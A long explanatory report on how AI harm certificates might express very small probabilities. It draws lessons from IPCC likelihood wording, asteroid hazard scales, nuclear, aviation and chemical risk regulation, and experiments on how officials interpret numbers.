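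Juanchich and colleagues interpret the lower agreement as a sign that "unlikely" suggests a dispute. It could also be that people who expect warming to reach 3°C think most scientists expect it too, and so reject the statement that it is unlikely without believing that scientists are divided. The sixth experiment, with 873 people, gives this reading some support. The wording made a large difference to perceived agreement when the forecast warming was lower than people expected, but no significant difference when it was higher. The researchers accept that prior beliefs limit the effect. Readers who expect AI to do harm might likewise doubt that experts would agree with "harm is exceptionally unlikely", whereas readers who already think AI is safe might not react to the phrase.

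The researchers recommend using positive phrases for outcomes that have scientific support and keeping "unlikely" for claims that readers can disregard. Earlier work by some of them suggests that the wording can affect decisions. In a computer game, fewer people evacuated when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that there was "a small probability" of one. But this research covers probabilities of roughly 10 to 33 per cent, and the participants in the new experiments were members of the British public. Nobody has tested the phrases on regulators or with a probability of one in a million.

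For the example certificate, "harm is exceptionally unlikely" could reassure people too much. It would direct their attention to reasons why the system is safe and might suggest that no model predicts the harm, although all three models give it some probability. "There is a small probability of harm" could alarm people too much, because participants took "a small probability" to mean about 15 per cent, which is 150,000 times the upper bound of one in a million. A neutral version could be "The models put the probability of harm between one in a billion and one in a million per system per year." This presents the harm as something that can happen, as the positive phrases do, and readers don't have to translate an adjective into a number. It also omits "less than", which may direct attention away from the harm, as "unlikely" does.

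Mastrandrea and colleagues also note evidence that readers interpret a likelihood phrase differently depending on how severe the consequences are. If so, "very unlikely" could convey one probability in a certificate about the risk of one death and another in a certificate about the risk of a thousand deaths. AI developers who rate risks in words such as "low" have the same problem.

### Allowing for errors that all the models share

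The IPCC has also had to decide how far to trust its models, and two of its practices apply directly to a certificate.

For its Fifth Assessment Report, published in 2013, the IPCC collected temperature projections from several dozen climate models. Under the highest emissions scenario, the 5–95% range of the models was 2.6 to 4.8°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with 1986–2005. Read as a probability, that range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, which would make it "very likely" on the IPCC's scale. The IPCC rated it only "likely", meaning at least 66 per cent, because the spread of the models leaves out some uncertainties.

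The main reason for caution is that climate models are not independent of one another. Research groups borrow each other's code, simplify clouds and oceans in similar ways and check their models against the same observations. If all the models share an error, their results can agree closely and still be wrong. Downgrading the range from "very likely" to "likely" accounts for this by leaving the range unchanged but raising the acceptable chance that the true value lies outside it from 10 per cent to as much as 34 per cent.

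A certifier could do the same. In the three-model example, the theorem guaranteed the bound of 10⁻⁶ with a probability of just under 95 per cent. If one company built the models from similar data, the certifier might say only that the probability of harm is "likely" to be below 10⁻⁶. This would at least stop readers from assuming that the 95 per cent accounts for all the uncertainty.

But the method works less well for a tiny probability than for a temperature. If warming turns out to be slightly outside the IPCC's range, it might be 5°C instead of 4.8°C, and plans made for 4.8°C would still be useful. If no model in M is adequate, though, the probability of harm might be a thousand times the bound, and readers couldn't tell that from a warning that the bound is only "likely" to hold. So the certifier would need to say how far the probability could exceed the bound if the models are wrong,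 as well as how likely they are to be wrong.

### Reporting what the models leave out

In its Sixth Assessment, the IPCC described "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes separately from its main ranges. The clearest case is sea level. Under very high emissions, the 2021 report gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, but added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because ice sheet collapse is not well enough understood. The IPCC had low confidence in that figure and drew it as a dashed line outside the shaded range, so that readers would not mistake it for part of the forecast.

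"Low-likelihood" is a slightly misleading name, since the IPCC's definition also covers outcomes whose probability is not well known. The World Climate Research Programme used a more accurate phrase, high-impact events "of poorly-known likelihood", when describing a workshop it held with the IPCC in November 2025. The name may also weaken the warning. In the first experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, 86 per cent of people who read "the likelihood is low" chose a reason why the event would not happen.

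The Seventh Assessment will give these events more space. Its outline includes a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *WCRP and IPCC Join Forces on High-Impact Events*. The chapter is in the physical science volume, and the IPCC (2026) opened the first draft of that volume to expert review from August to October 2026.

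In a harm certificate, the equivalent would be a short statement of what M omits, such as "The models do not cover harm from several systems acting together. Such harm could exceed class S, and the bound does not apply to it." This needs no number, and an official would learn far more from it than from "given model set M".

A developer might object that such a list has no natural end and that journalists will report only the worst item. The second worry has some basis, since some Oregon participants believed the top of a range. The IPCC's example suggests a way to limit the list. The IPCC could describe how an ice sheet might collapse and explain why the usual models did not settle the question, and it did not list every conceivable disaster. A certifier could likewise list only routes to harm for which someone can describe a mechanism.

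### A scale for asteroids

Astronomers have a scale designed for rare disasters, the Torino scale, which the planetary scientist Richard Binzel devised and a conference in Turin adopted in 1999. It gives an asteroid a whole number from 0 to 10 based on the probability of a collision and the energy of the impact. Level 0 means the chance of a collision is effectively zero or the object is too small to do damage. Level 3 means at least a 1 per cent chance of a collision that could destroy a local area. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen.

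The Torino scale for asteroid hazards had a prominent test in early 2025. Astronomers had discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid an estimated 40 to 90 metres across, at the end of December 2024. By late January they put its chance of hitting the earth on 22 December 2032 above 1 per cent, which made it level 3. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1 per cent on 18 February, but within a week it had fallen to about 0.004 per cent and the asteroid was back at level 0.

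The rise and sudden fall are normal and can happen without any change in an asteroid's orbit. As a simplified example, suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross the earth's path somewhere on a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a collision is 1.3 per cent. Better observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent. If the next observations shorten the line so that the earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero.

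A certificate's figures can change in the same way. In the three-model example, new evidence that ruled out model A, the most optimistic, would roughly double the best estimate, from 1 to 2.1 in 100 million, even though the system had not changed. The official description of Torino level 3 prepares readers for revisions by saying that new observations will most likely lower the level to 0. A certifier usually can't promise which way the next revision will go, but could say in advance what evidence would change the figure.

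On the IPCC scale, the peak figure of 3.1 per cent was "very unlikely", which hardly suggests a need to act. The Torino scale has the further advantage of taking account of what the asteroid could destroy, so level 3 means that astronomers should pay attention, as should the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away. A similar scale for AI would put "at least one death" and "at least a thousand deaths" at different levels even if both had the same probability.

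Such a scale would still not separate the certificate's figures very well. For an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4, a chance of 0.004 per cent (40 in a million) is already level 0, so one in a million and one in a billion would both be level 0 too. The episode also doesn't show that the scale improved public understanding, because news reports gave the percentage as well and there was no comparison group.

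For small probabilities, specialists use the Palermo scale, which compares the risk from one asteroid with the background risk from all others of at least the same energy:

Palermo value = log₁₀ [ p / (f × t) ]

Here p is the probability of the collision, f is the average number of impacts per year with at least that energy, and t is the number of years until the possible collision. A value of 0 means the asteroid poses the same risk as the background, and −2 means it poses a hundredth of that risk. At its peak, 2024 YR4 had a value of about −0.18, or two thirds of the background risk, so such an impact before the end of 2032 was still slightly more likely to come from an unknown asteroid.

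The same formula could compare an AI system with whatever it replaces. If people doing the same job cause harm of class S at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the certificate's upper bound of 10⁻⁶ has a value of −2 and its lower end of 10⁻⁹ a value of −5. The scale therefore distinguishes two figures that every verbal scale describes with the same term. However, it needs a reliable background rate, and anyone unused to logarithms will find −5 no clearer than 10⁻⁹.

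### The case for words

Verbal phrases have some advantages over numbers. "One in a million" may suggest that the assessor knows the probability more precisely than is possible, while a phrase is openly vague. Phrases are also easy to say aloud, and speakers can use them to give advice. Calling an event "unlikely" tells listeners that it may be reasonable to put the possibility aside. People who find percentages difficult may also understand a familiar word better than a number with six zeros.

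Advocates of numbers reply that a numerical range also conveys imprecision, and shows the reader how much. In 1951, the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent discovered that he and his colleagues had agreed on a phrase without noticing that they understood it differently. His office had written that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but his colleagues' figures ran from 20 to 80 per cent. Van der Bles and colleagues also found that vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more than numerical ranges did.

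Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them in numbers, which Ido Erev and Brent Cohen called the "preference paradox" in 1990. A company that certifies its own system has more reason than most speakers to prefer vague words, because a claim that harm is "exceptionally unlikely" is hard to prove wrong.

One standard argument for numbers is that they can be checked against outcomes, but it is weaker than usual for a certificate. When a weather forecaster says "30 per cent" on many days, it should rain on about 30 per cent of them. Checking a bound of one in a million in this way would take about three million system-years without harm, which is 30 years for a fleet of 100,000 systems, and the software would probably have changed many times by then. However, an official can compare the number with a legal limit and multiply it by the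 size of the fleet from the first day, which is not possible with "exceptionally unlikely".

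## How have regulators of nuclear power, aircraft and chemicals reported tiny probabilities?

Regulators have put numbers on rare disasters for about seventy years, and they often use "one in a million", but its meaning varies by industry. US nuclear regulators compare their safety goals with an average over the values that analysts consider possible. Aircraft regulators set a target for a design, and chemical regulators calculate a deliberate overestimate. People have misread the number in each industry.

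### Reactors and meteors

In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory told Congress that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around 10⁻⁶ per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

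The commission later paid for a proper calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator by the time they finished, published their work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backwards from a failed safety system to the broken pumps, stuck valves and operator mistakes that could have caused it. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the core loses its cooling once in 10 million reactor-years. If every fault that stops one pump also stops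 the other, which engineers call common cause failure, the core loses its cooling once in 100,000 reactor-years.

The study's summary, which few members of the public or policymakers read beyond, gives several probabilities for the same reactors.

| Event | Probability per year |
|---|---|
| A core melt at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 200 |
| A core melt at one particular reactor | 1 in 20,000 |
| An accident at any of 100 reactors that soon kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 1 million |
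| A particular person living near a reactor dies in a reactor accident | 1 in 5 billion |

At these rates, 100 reactors running for 30 years would have about a 14 per cent chance of at least one core melt, although Rasmussen's team thought a melt would most likely kill nobody. The NRC quoted the one-in-five-billion figure in its press release.

The summary notes that the third figure in the table happens to match the estimated chance that a meteor would hit an American town and kill 1,000 people. But the comparison counts only deaths soon after the accident. The summary also estimates that an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year at first. Most of the cases would occur over a few decades, and the total could reach thousands. The summary compares the 170 with the 17,000 cancers a year that the ten million exposed people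 would get anyway, which makes the extra cases look negligible.

### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the summary, and in 1977 the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the whole study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study as an honest effort and a substantial advance. They couldn't tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it understated the uncertainty in them, though they couldn't say by how much. The summary had given that uncertainty as a factor of five in either direction.

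Their reasons included too little data on many components, a lack of good numbers for common cause failures, and mistakes in the statistics. Other errors pushed the estimate up, such as leaving out operators' ability to improvise in an emergency. The summary had also said the team was unlikely to have overlooked an important type of accident. Lewis and colleagues replied that no set of event and fault trees can be complete, so any such calculation is open to revision.

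By 1978, no commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, but Lewis and colleagues noted that a clean record gives at best an upper bound on the probability of one. The largest reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years, which supports a 95 per cent confidence limit of roughly 1 in 100 per reactor per year. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was 200 times lower, and the evidence for the difference came only from its fault and event trees and the judgements that went into them.

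On 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the summary. The commissioners also said they did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable, in a statement their chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie 1979). Staff could still use the study's method to compare designs or to find the most dangerous sequences of failures. But anyone who compared nuclear risks with other risks now had to give the wide range of uncertainty and mention how hard it is to be confident in an estimate far below what experience can confirm.

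NRC staff had already searched their files for uses of the study. They found only three that needed reconsidering, so the study's number had rarely decided anything by itself. But most of the agency's correspondence about the study failed to qualify its uncertainties properly. The staff's survey survives among papers that Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer and not the panel's chairman, sent to the parties in a licensing case.

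Lewis's panel had concluded that nobody knew the risk from reactors as precisely as the study suggested, not that reactors were more dangerous than it estimated. Presenters on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* lost this distinction when they told television viewers that the government had found some of its reassurance about nuclear safety "unfounded".

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. If the probability of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of one within the first 500 reactor-years was about 2.5 per cent. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range, it was about 12 per cent. One accident is not enough evidence to tell which figure was closer.

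The Three Mile Island accident did support another of the Rasmussen study's results, that small leaks and human error were major sources of risk. Federal research had concentrated on large pipe breaks, and Whipple (1986), in *Fundamentals of Risk Assessment*, notes that its priorities changed only after the accident and many further studies. The NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, describes the study as "rescued by a major reactor accident".

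### A goal for the average

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island also prompted the NRC to say how safe a reactor should be. The NRC published its safety goals in 1986 as a policy statement. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) points out that they are not a regulation, though they have influenced many regulatory decisions. The general goal is that people near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". The numerical goals are that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that these people face anyway, and that a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of dying from cancer. These additions are about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year, respectively.

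Those limits are hard to check directly, so the staff also use a simpler limit of one instance of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

The NRC compares its goals with the mean of the analysts' probability distribution, which allows for uncertainty "implicitly" (NRC, 1999). Suppose the median estimate for core damage is 1 in 20,000 and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the 95th percentile is five times the median, the mean is about 1 in 12,000, which meets the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the 95th percentile is 30 times the median, the mean rises to about 1 in 2,400 and the reactor exceeds the limit, even with the same median. An analyst who understates the uncertainty can therefore make a reactor that exceeds the limit appear to meet it. If the NRC used the 95th percentile instead of the mean, the reactor would exceed the limit in both cases.

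In the example certificate, the best estimate of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to the NRC's mean. An official who compared the upper bound of 10⁻⁶ with a goal set for means would be a hundred times stricter than the NRC. But a mean includes only the uncertainty that analysts have put into it, so in its guidance the NRC also asks staff to consider whether the models are wrong or incomplete.

Averages over a year can also hide short periods of danger. The NRC (1998) considered a separate goal for temporary conditions, such as maintenance with the cooling water partly drained, when the risk can be much higher. An AI system might similarly be riskiest just after it is updated or given new permissions.

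Britain uses two figures, whereas the NRC has one limit for each kind of risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set them out in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised 1992) and later applied them to other industries. A risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per year for any member of the public is normally intolerable, and a risk below 10⁻⁶ is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Britain's nuclear regulator now uses the same figures as its target for the risk that accidents at a site pose to anyone outside it.

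When a regulator sets two thresholds, an operator whose risk of two in a million falls between them doesn't automatically fail. It has to show what else it could do to reduce the risk and why it hasn't done it. An official can discuss those options with the operator even when the estimate is rough, as long as the true risk is unlikely to exceed the upper threshold of 10⁻⁴.

### One in a billion per flight hour

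Aircraft regulators use even smaller numbers but depend on them less. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any failure condition that could destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable". Its current advisory circular, AC 25.1309-1B (2024), defines this as an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. Less serious conditions have looser targets of about 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" ones and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones.

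The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from rough arithmetic. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all catastrophic system failures together a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then divided this equally among 100 possible failure conditions, a number they guessed for convenience, which gave each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

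The limit of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour applies to each failure condition, but a passenger might think it describes the whole aircraft. If a fleet of 5,000 aircraft flies 15 million hours a year, one failure condition exactly at the limit will cause a catastrophe about once in 67 years, and 100 such conditions will cause about three every two years. Most conditions should be well below the limit in practice, but a reader who sees only 10⁻⁹ wouldn't know to ask how many conditions there are or how close they are to the limit.

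Nobody can measure such a rate before approving a design. To show with 95 per cent confidence that one failure condition meets the target, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without that failure, or 200 years of flying by the same fleet. Manufacturers instead estimate the rate using fault trees built from component data, and the FAA adds requirements that need no probability. Since 2024, for example, the general rule for aircraft systems has explicitly required that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure.

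Aircraft regulators accept evidence about how software was developed instead of a probability that it will fail. Software faults are design errors that are present from the start, so engineers can't estimate how often software "breaks" as they would for a pump. The industry standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, covering matters such as tracing every requirement to tested code. A manufacturer that meets them still can't claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ on that basis. This is probably the closest precedent in aviation for an AI system.

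The Boeing 737 MAX showed how the scheme can fail. Boeing added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when one sensor reported too steep an angle. It classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. That classification allowed a probability of up to 10⁻⁵ per hour and did not trigger the stricter treatment of single failures required for catastrophic conditions. False sensor readings activated the software on two aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The mistake was in deciding which limit applied, so more precise fault-tree arithmetic wouldn't have helped. A harm certificate could fail in the same way if its writers are too lenient in deciding which events belong in class S.

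### Cancer estimates that are meant to be high

Chemical regulators want to know about cancer risks near one in a million, but a typical experiment uses about fifty animals per dose. Even if none of the fifty gets a tumour, the true risk at that dose could be nearly 6 per cent.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates small cancer risks by extrapolating from tests at high doses. Suppose that, after allowing for statistical error and for differences between animals and people, a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight might cause cancer in 10 per cent of people. If nobody knows how the chemical causes cancer, the EPA draws a straight line from that point down to zero risk at zero dose. A dose 100,000 times smaller then has an estimated risk 100,000 times smaller, or one in a million. The EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) keep the straight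 line as the default in such cases, and ask for a central estimate as well as bounds where possible.

The straight line is a cautious choice because the true risk at one hundred-thousandth of the tested dose could be zero if the body repairs the damage from small doses. Whipple explains that the EPA called its figures "plausible upper bounds" rather than risk estimates, and generally took the lower bound to be zero. In its 1986 guidelines, the EPA told assessors that the true risk was unknown and "may be as low as zero". The Oregon experiments tested how citizens interpreted such wording.

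EPA staff tended to drop the words "upper bound" as they passed estimates up to senior officials. In *EPA Memorandum from Henry Habicht*, written in February 1992, Habicht complained that staff had often "boiled down" the assessment to a single number by the time results reached the final decision-maker. He was the deputy administrator whose instructions prompted the Oregon experiments, and he received such numbers himself. He ordered staff never to separate a numerical estimate from its description, though they could shorten the description in a brief report.

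In one of his examples, two risks are both given as 10⁻⁶, one for an average person and the other for the most exposed person. These risks are not equal, but many readers had treated them as if they were. The guidance attached to the memorandum also separates two kinds of high figure that people often confuse. A "high end" estimate describes real people, roughly the most exposed tenth of the population. A "bounding estimate" is deliberately set beyond anyone's actual exposure, so that the assessor can say the risk is "not greater than" some value. The upper bound in the example certificate is the same kind of figure as a bounding estimate.

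The EPA's *Guidance For Risk Characterization* updates the policy without substantial revision, though it puts more emphasis on explaining default assumptions. The EPA's *Risk Characterization Handbook* later turned the policy into instructions for staff. Neither document proves that decision-makers understood the assessments better, which would have required testing their understanding.

### How one in a million became a line

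In the 1970s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) settled on a lifetime risk of one in a million as its screening level for traces of cancer-causing animal drugs in meat. Regulators could ignore risks below that level and would look more closely at those above it. The EPA's 1990 rule for cleaning up hazardous waste sites also starts from one in a million, but lets officials accept lifetime risks of up to 1 in 10,000 after considering cost, practicality and other factors.

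A site with an estimated risk of 20 in a million is within the range that the EPA may accept, and that estimate is an upper bound on a risk that could be zero. But a resident who hears only that the starting point is one in a million, and that the local site is at 20 in a million, will reasonably conclude that the site is twenty times over the limit. The resident's arithmetic is correct, but nobody has explained what the numbers are for. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a site at half of one in a million may seem officially "safe" even if the assessment left out an important chemical.

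People who quote a tiny probability may also leave out the period it covers. The FDA and EPA figures cover a lifetime, whereas the British figure and the example certificate cover a year. A risk of one in a million per year adds up to about 70 in a million over 70 years. A developer who used the example certificate to claim to meet "the one-in-a-million standard used for chemicals" would therefore be wrong by a factor of about 70, and the two harms might not be comparable anyway.

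In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the US Supreme Court struck down a new limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, in workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1 without estimating how many workers this would save. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four of the justices that the agency first had to show a "significant risk". If a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, he wrote, the risk clearly could not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant.

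The odds in Stevens's two examples differ by a factor of a million, but one in a billion is the risk from a single drink, while one in a thousand is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who has four drinks a day for 70 years has about 100,000 drinks and a total risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is only ten times lower than the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. If all 226 million Americans at the time drank that much, about 330 would die from it each year.

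Stevens said that he was not imposing a "mathematical straitjacket", and the Court set no threshold between the two figures. The agency has nevertheless used his illustration of one in a thousand, applied over a working lifetime, as a benchmark for significant risk ever since. In 1987 it adopted the same limit of 1 part per million for benzene, this time with an estimate of the risk. The FDA's screening figure became a working threshold in a similar way.

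### What can carry over to AI

The industries differ in what their numbers describe and in what supports them.

| Industry | Figure | Kind of number | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | 10⁻⁴ core damage per reactor-year | Limit for a mean estimate | Component data, fault trees and operating experience |
| Aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | Design target | Accident records, fault trees and rules for development |
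| Chemicals | 10⁻⁶ over a lifetime | Screening level for an upper bound | Animal tests and a cautious extrapolation |

AI developers have much less accident data than these regulators had, and less agreement about how their systems can fail. Aircraft regulators could start from a record of one serious accident per million flight hours. The most capable AI systems have no comparable record, and developers replace them within months. Engineers also broadly agree on how a valve can fail, although Lewis and colleagues warned that fault trees that treat a valve as either open or closed represent a leaking valve poorly. There is no agreed list of failure modes for a system that writes software or negotiates with people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI and that specialists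 have made only limited use of established reliability and hazard methods for it, although some have begun to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation.

Using risk calculations to compare versions of a system is probably the nuclear practice that transfers best to AI. If an assessor applies the same risk models to two versions, errors that affect both equally cancel out, so the comparison may be sound even when neither absolute figure is. The errors won't cancel if the new version can do something the models ignore, such as spending money or recruiting other AI systems.

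A certifier of AI could adopt aviation's rule against single failures, which can be applied without a failure record. Under this rule, the failure of any one safeguard must not be able to lead to harm of class S. But if a developer uses one copy of an AI model to supervise another, both may miss the same thing. This is the same problem as with the two emergency pumps, so the certifier would have to treat the copies as one safeguard until there was evidence that they fail separately. Copying aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ would achieve little, because it rests on an accident record and an assumed hundred failure conditions, and AI has no counterpart to either.

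Of the three fields, chemical regulation uses wording closest to that of a harm certificate. Certifiers can use Habicht's rule about keeping numbers with their descriptions as it stands, but they would need to change the EPA's caveat. The EPA's straight-line estimate usually overstates the risk, so the agency mainly needed to tell readers that the true risk might be far lower, perhaps zero. With a model-conditional bound, the main danger is that the true probability is higher than the bound, so a certifier who borrowed the EPA's sentence would warn readers about error in the wrong direction.

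## Do officials and experts read these numbers better than the public?

Most experiments on how people judge large and small risks used students or members of the public. An official who receives a harm certificate may have training, colleagues to consult and time to ask questions. The few experiments on officials suggest that they respond to the size of a number somewhat more than the public does, but still far too little. Their rules and interests can also lead them to distort a probability that everyone involved understands.

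### Ten times the effect, twice the value

The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* reports that 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies took part in a 2021 experiment on how they value government programmes. Toma and Bell (2022) describe the design in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*. Each official read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and gave the most they would support spending on each. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and whether they improved the final outcome or only an intermediate one. Toma and Bell combined these features into one measure of impact.

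They report the results as an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in the stated value when impact rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, people would value a programme with ten times the impact ten times as much. They also tested 500 members of the American public and tried two aids. One aid showed two similar programmes side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", gave the yearly cost per person affected, which readers could have worked out themselves.

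| Group | Elasticity | Value placed on ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Public, no aid | 0.21 | 1.6 times as much |
| Officials, no aid | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much |
| Public, with an aid | 0.42 | 2.6 times as much |
| Officials, impact calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times as much |
| Officials, side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times as much |

Officials did better than the public, but members of the public with an aid did better than officials without one. All three of the officials' ratios fall within the range found in the arsenic experiments on students.

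The calculator gave officials no new facts but still changed their answers, so part of the problem must have been the difficulty of the sums. Officials can also have good reasons for a low elasticity, such as a fixed budget or the political value of launching any programme at all. Officials with more experience of the kind of programme described were more sensitive to its impact. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that experience with evaluation made no difference, so knowing the subject may help more than knowing evaluation methods.

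These judgements were about benefits, and nobody knows whether the same elasticity applies to tiny probabilities. If it did, unaided officials would treat the thousandfold difference between one in a million and one in a billion as roughly tenfold.

A much larger survey suggests that officials also pay little attention to how researchers obtained a number. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of imaginary programme evaluations and asked which programme, if any, they would recommend. A large effect raised the chance of a recommendation by 28 percentage points compared with no effect. Raising the number of people studied from 20 to 5,000 added only 3.2 points. Using a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

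Officials even rated research as more rigorous when it reported larger effects, though nothing else about it had changed. A reader of harm certificates could make the same mistake and assume that a bound of 10⁻⁹ comes from better models than a bound of 10⁻⁶. The smaller bound may come from a worse set of models that leaves out the dangerous one.

Officials were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the effect as a percentage change than when they read it in percentage points. The two wordings give very different figures for a certificate. Lowering its bound from one in a million to one in a billion is a cut of 99.9 per cent, or of about 0.0001 percentage points.

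### Wide and narrow intervals

Readers should give less weight to a more uncertain result. Suppose an official has a rough estimate of a programme's effect and then sees a new study. If the study is as uncertain as the official's estimate, the official should move halfway towards its result. If the study's margin of error is three times as wide as the estimate's, the official should move only a tenth of the way.

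Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested this on 400 people, most of them at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops or offices. About a fifth were policymakers in government agencies, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw results with wide, narrow or no confidence intervals, then revised their probabilities.

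Participants in Vivalt and Coville's study gave too little weight to the width of the interval, and changed their estimates more in response to good news than bad. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, someone with both biases would think a programme about 9 per cent more effective than a consistent reasoner would, and their 95 per cent range would be about 31 per cent too narrow. They found no clear difference in these biases between policymakers, researchers and online workers recruited for comparison. However, policymakers started out more certain than researchers, though they knew the programmes less well.

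The evidence on interval width is weaker than the evidence on good news, because only one of the three main tests was statistically significant. Participants also reacted sensibly to width when they divided real money between programmes and further research. Those who saw wide intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to the programme in question and 5.7 points more to research. People may notice that a result is imprecise and act on that without adjusting their probabilities by the right amount.

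Participants came closer to the correct adjustment when they saw the number of people studied instead of the equivalent confidence interval. A harm certificate can't do the same, because its range has no sample size, but its writers could at least state how many system-years of operation they used to check the models.

### Negotiators and thirty climate models

The closest test of how officials read the output of several models took place at COP21, the 2015 climate conference in Paris. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers there, more than half of them active negotiators. Each estimated the probability that warming by 2100 would fall in each of four ranges, from below 2°C to above 4°C. They then saw forecasts from 30 climate models for a specific emissions path and estimated the probabilities again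 for that path.

Only 18 per cent of participants gave initial probabilities that added up to 100 per cent. After seeing the models' forecasts, 19 per cent adopted them almost exactly and 61 per cent moved towards them, but on average the new answers were closer to participants' earlier beliefs than to the forecasts. European business students who had prepared for a mock negotiation were no better at making their probabilities add up, but they moved closer to the forecasts.

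Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone without special knowledge should have reported the forecasts. That is a little harsh, since the IPCC itself treats the spread of its models as too narrow. But doubt about the models justifies spreading probability more widely, not returning to one's first guess. The policymakers were also more confident in their first guesses than the students were. Negotiators stayed further from the forecasts than other policymakers did, possibly because they were reluctant to depart from their country's position. Some people may also have misunderstood the task and allowed for doubt about whether emissions would follow the stated path.

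The format made some difference to the policymakers. One group saw a box covering the middle 90 per cent of forecasts, another also saw dots for the models outside the box, and a third saw a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw every model were more likely to move towards the forecasts, except for warming above 4°C, the most extreme category. The students' answers did not depend on the format, so a study of students alone would have missed the effect.

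For the example certificate, a similar graphic would show models A, B and C as three separate dots on a logarithmic scale. The Paris result gives some reason to try it with officials, but the exception is worrying because a harm certificate concerns only an extreme outcome.

### Tiny numbers in court

Lawyers and forensic scientists regularly deal with probabilities below one in a million. When a suspect's DNA matches a trace from a crime scene, an expert reports the probability that a random person would match by coincidence. *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2003) collects cases in which judges, lawyers and even DNA experts mistook this probability for the probability that the suspect was innocent, or that somebody else had left the trace.

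If one person in a million has a given profile, about 60 people in a country of 60 million will have it. Without other evidence, the match narrows the search to those 60 but doesn't show which of them left the trace.

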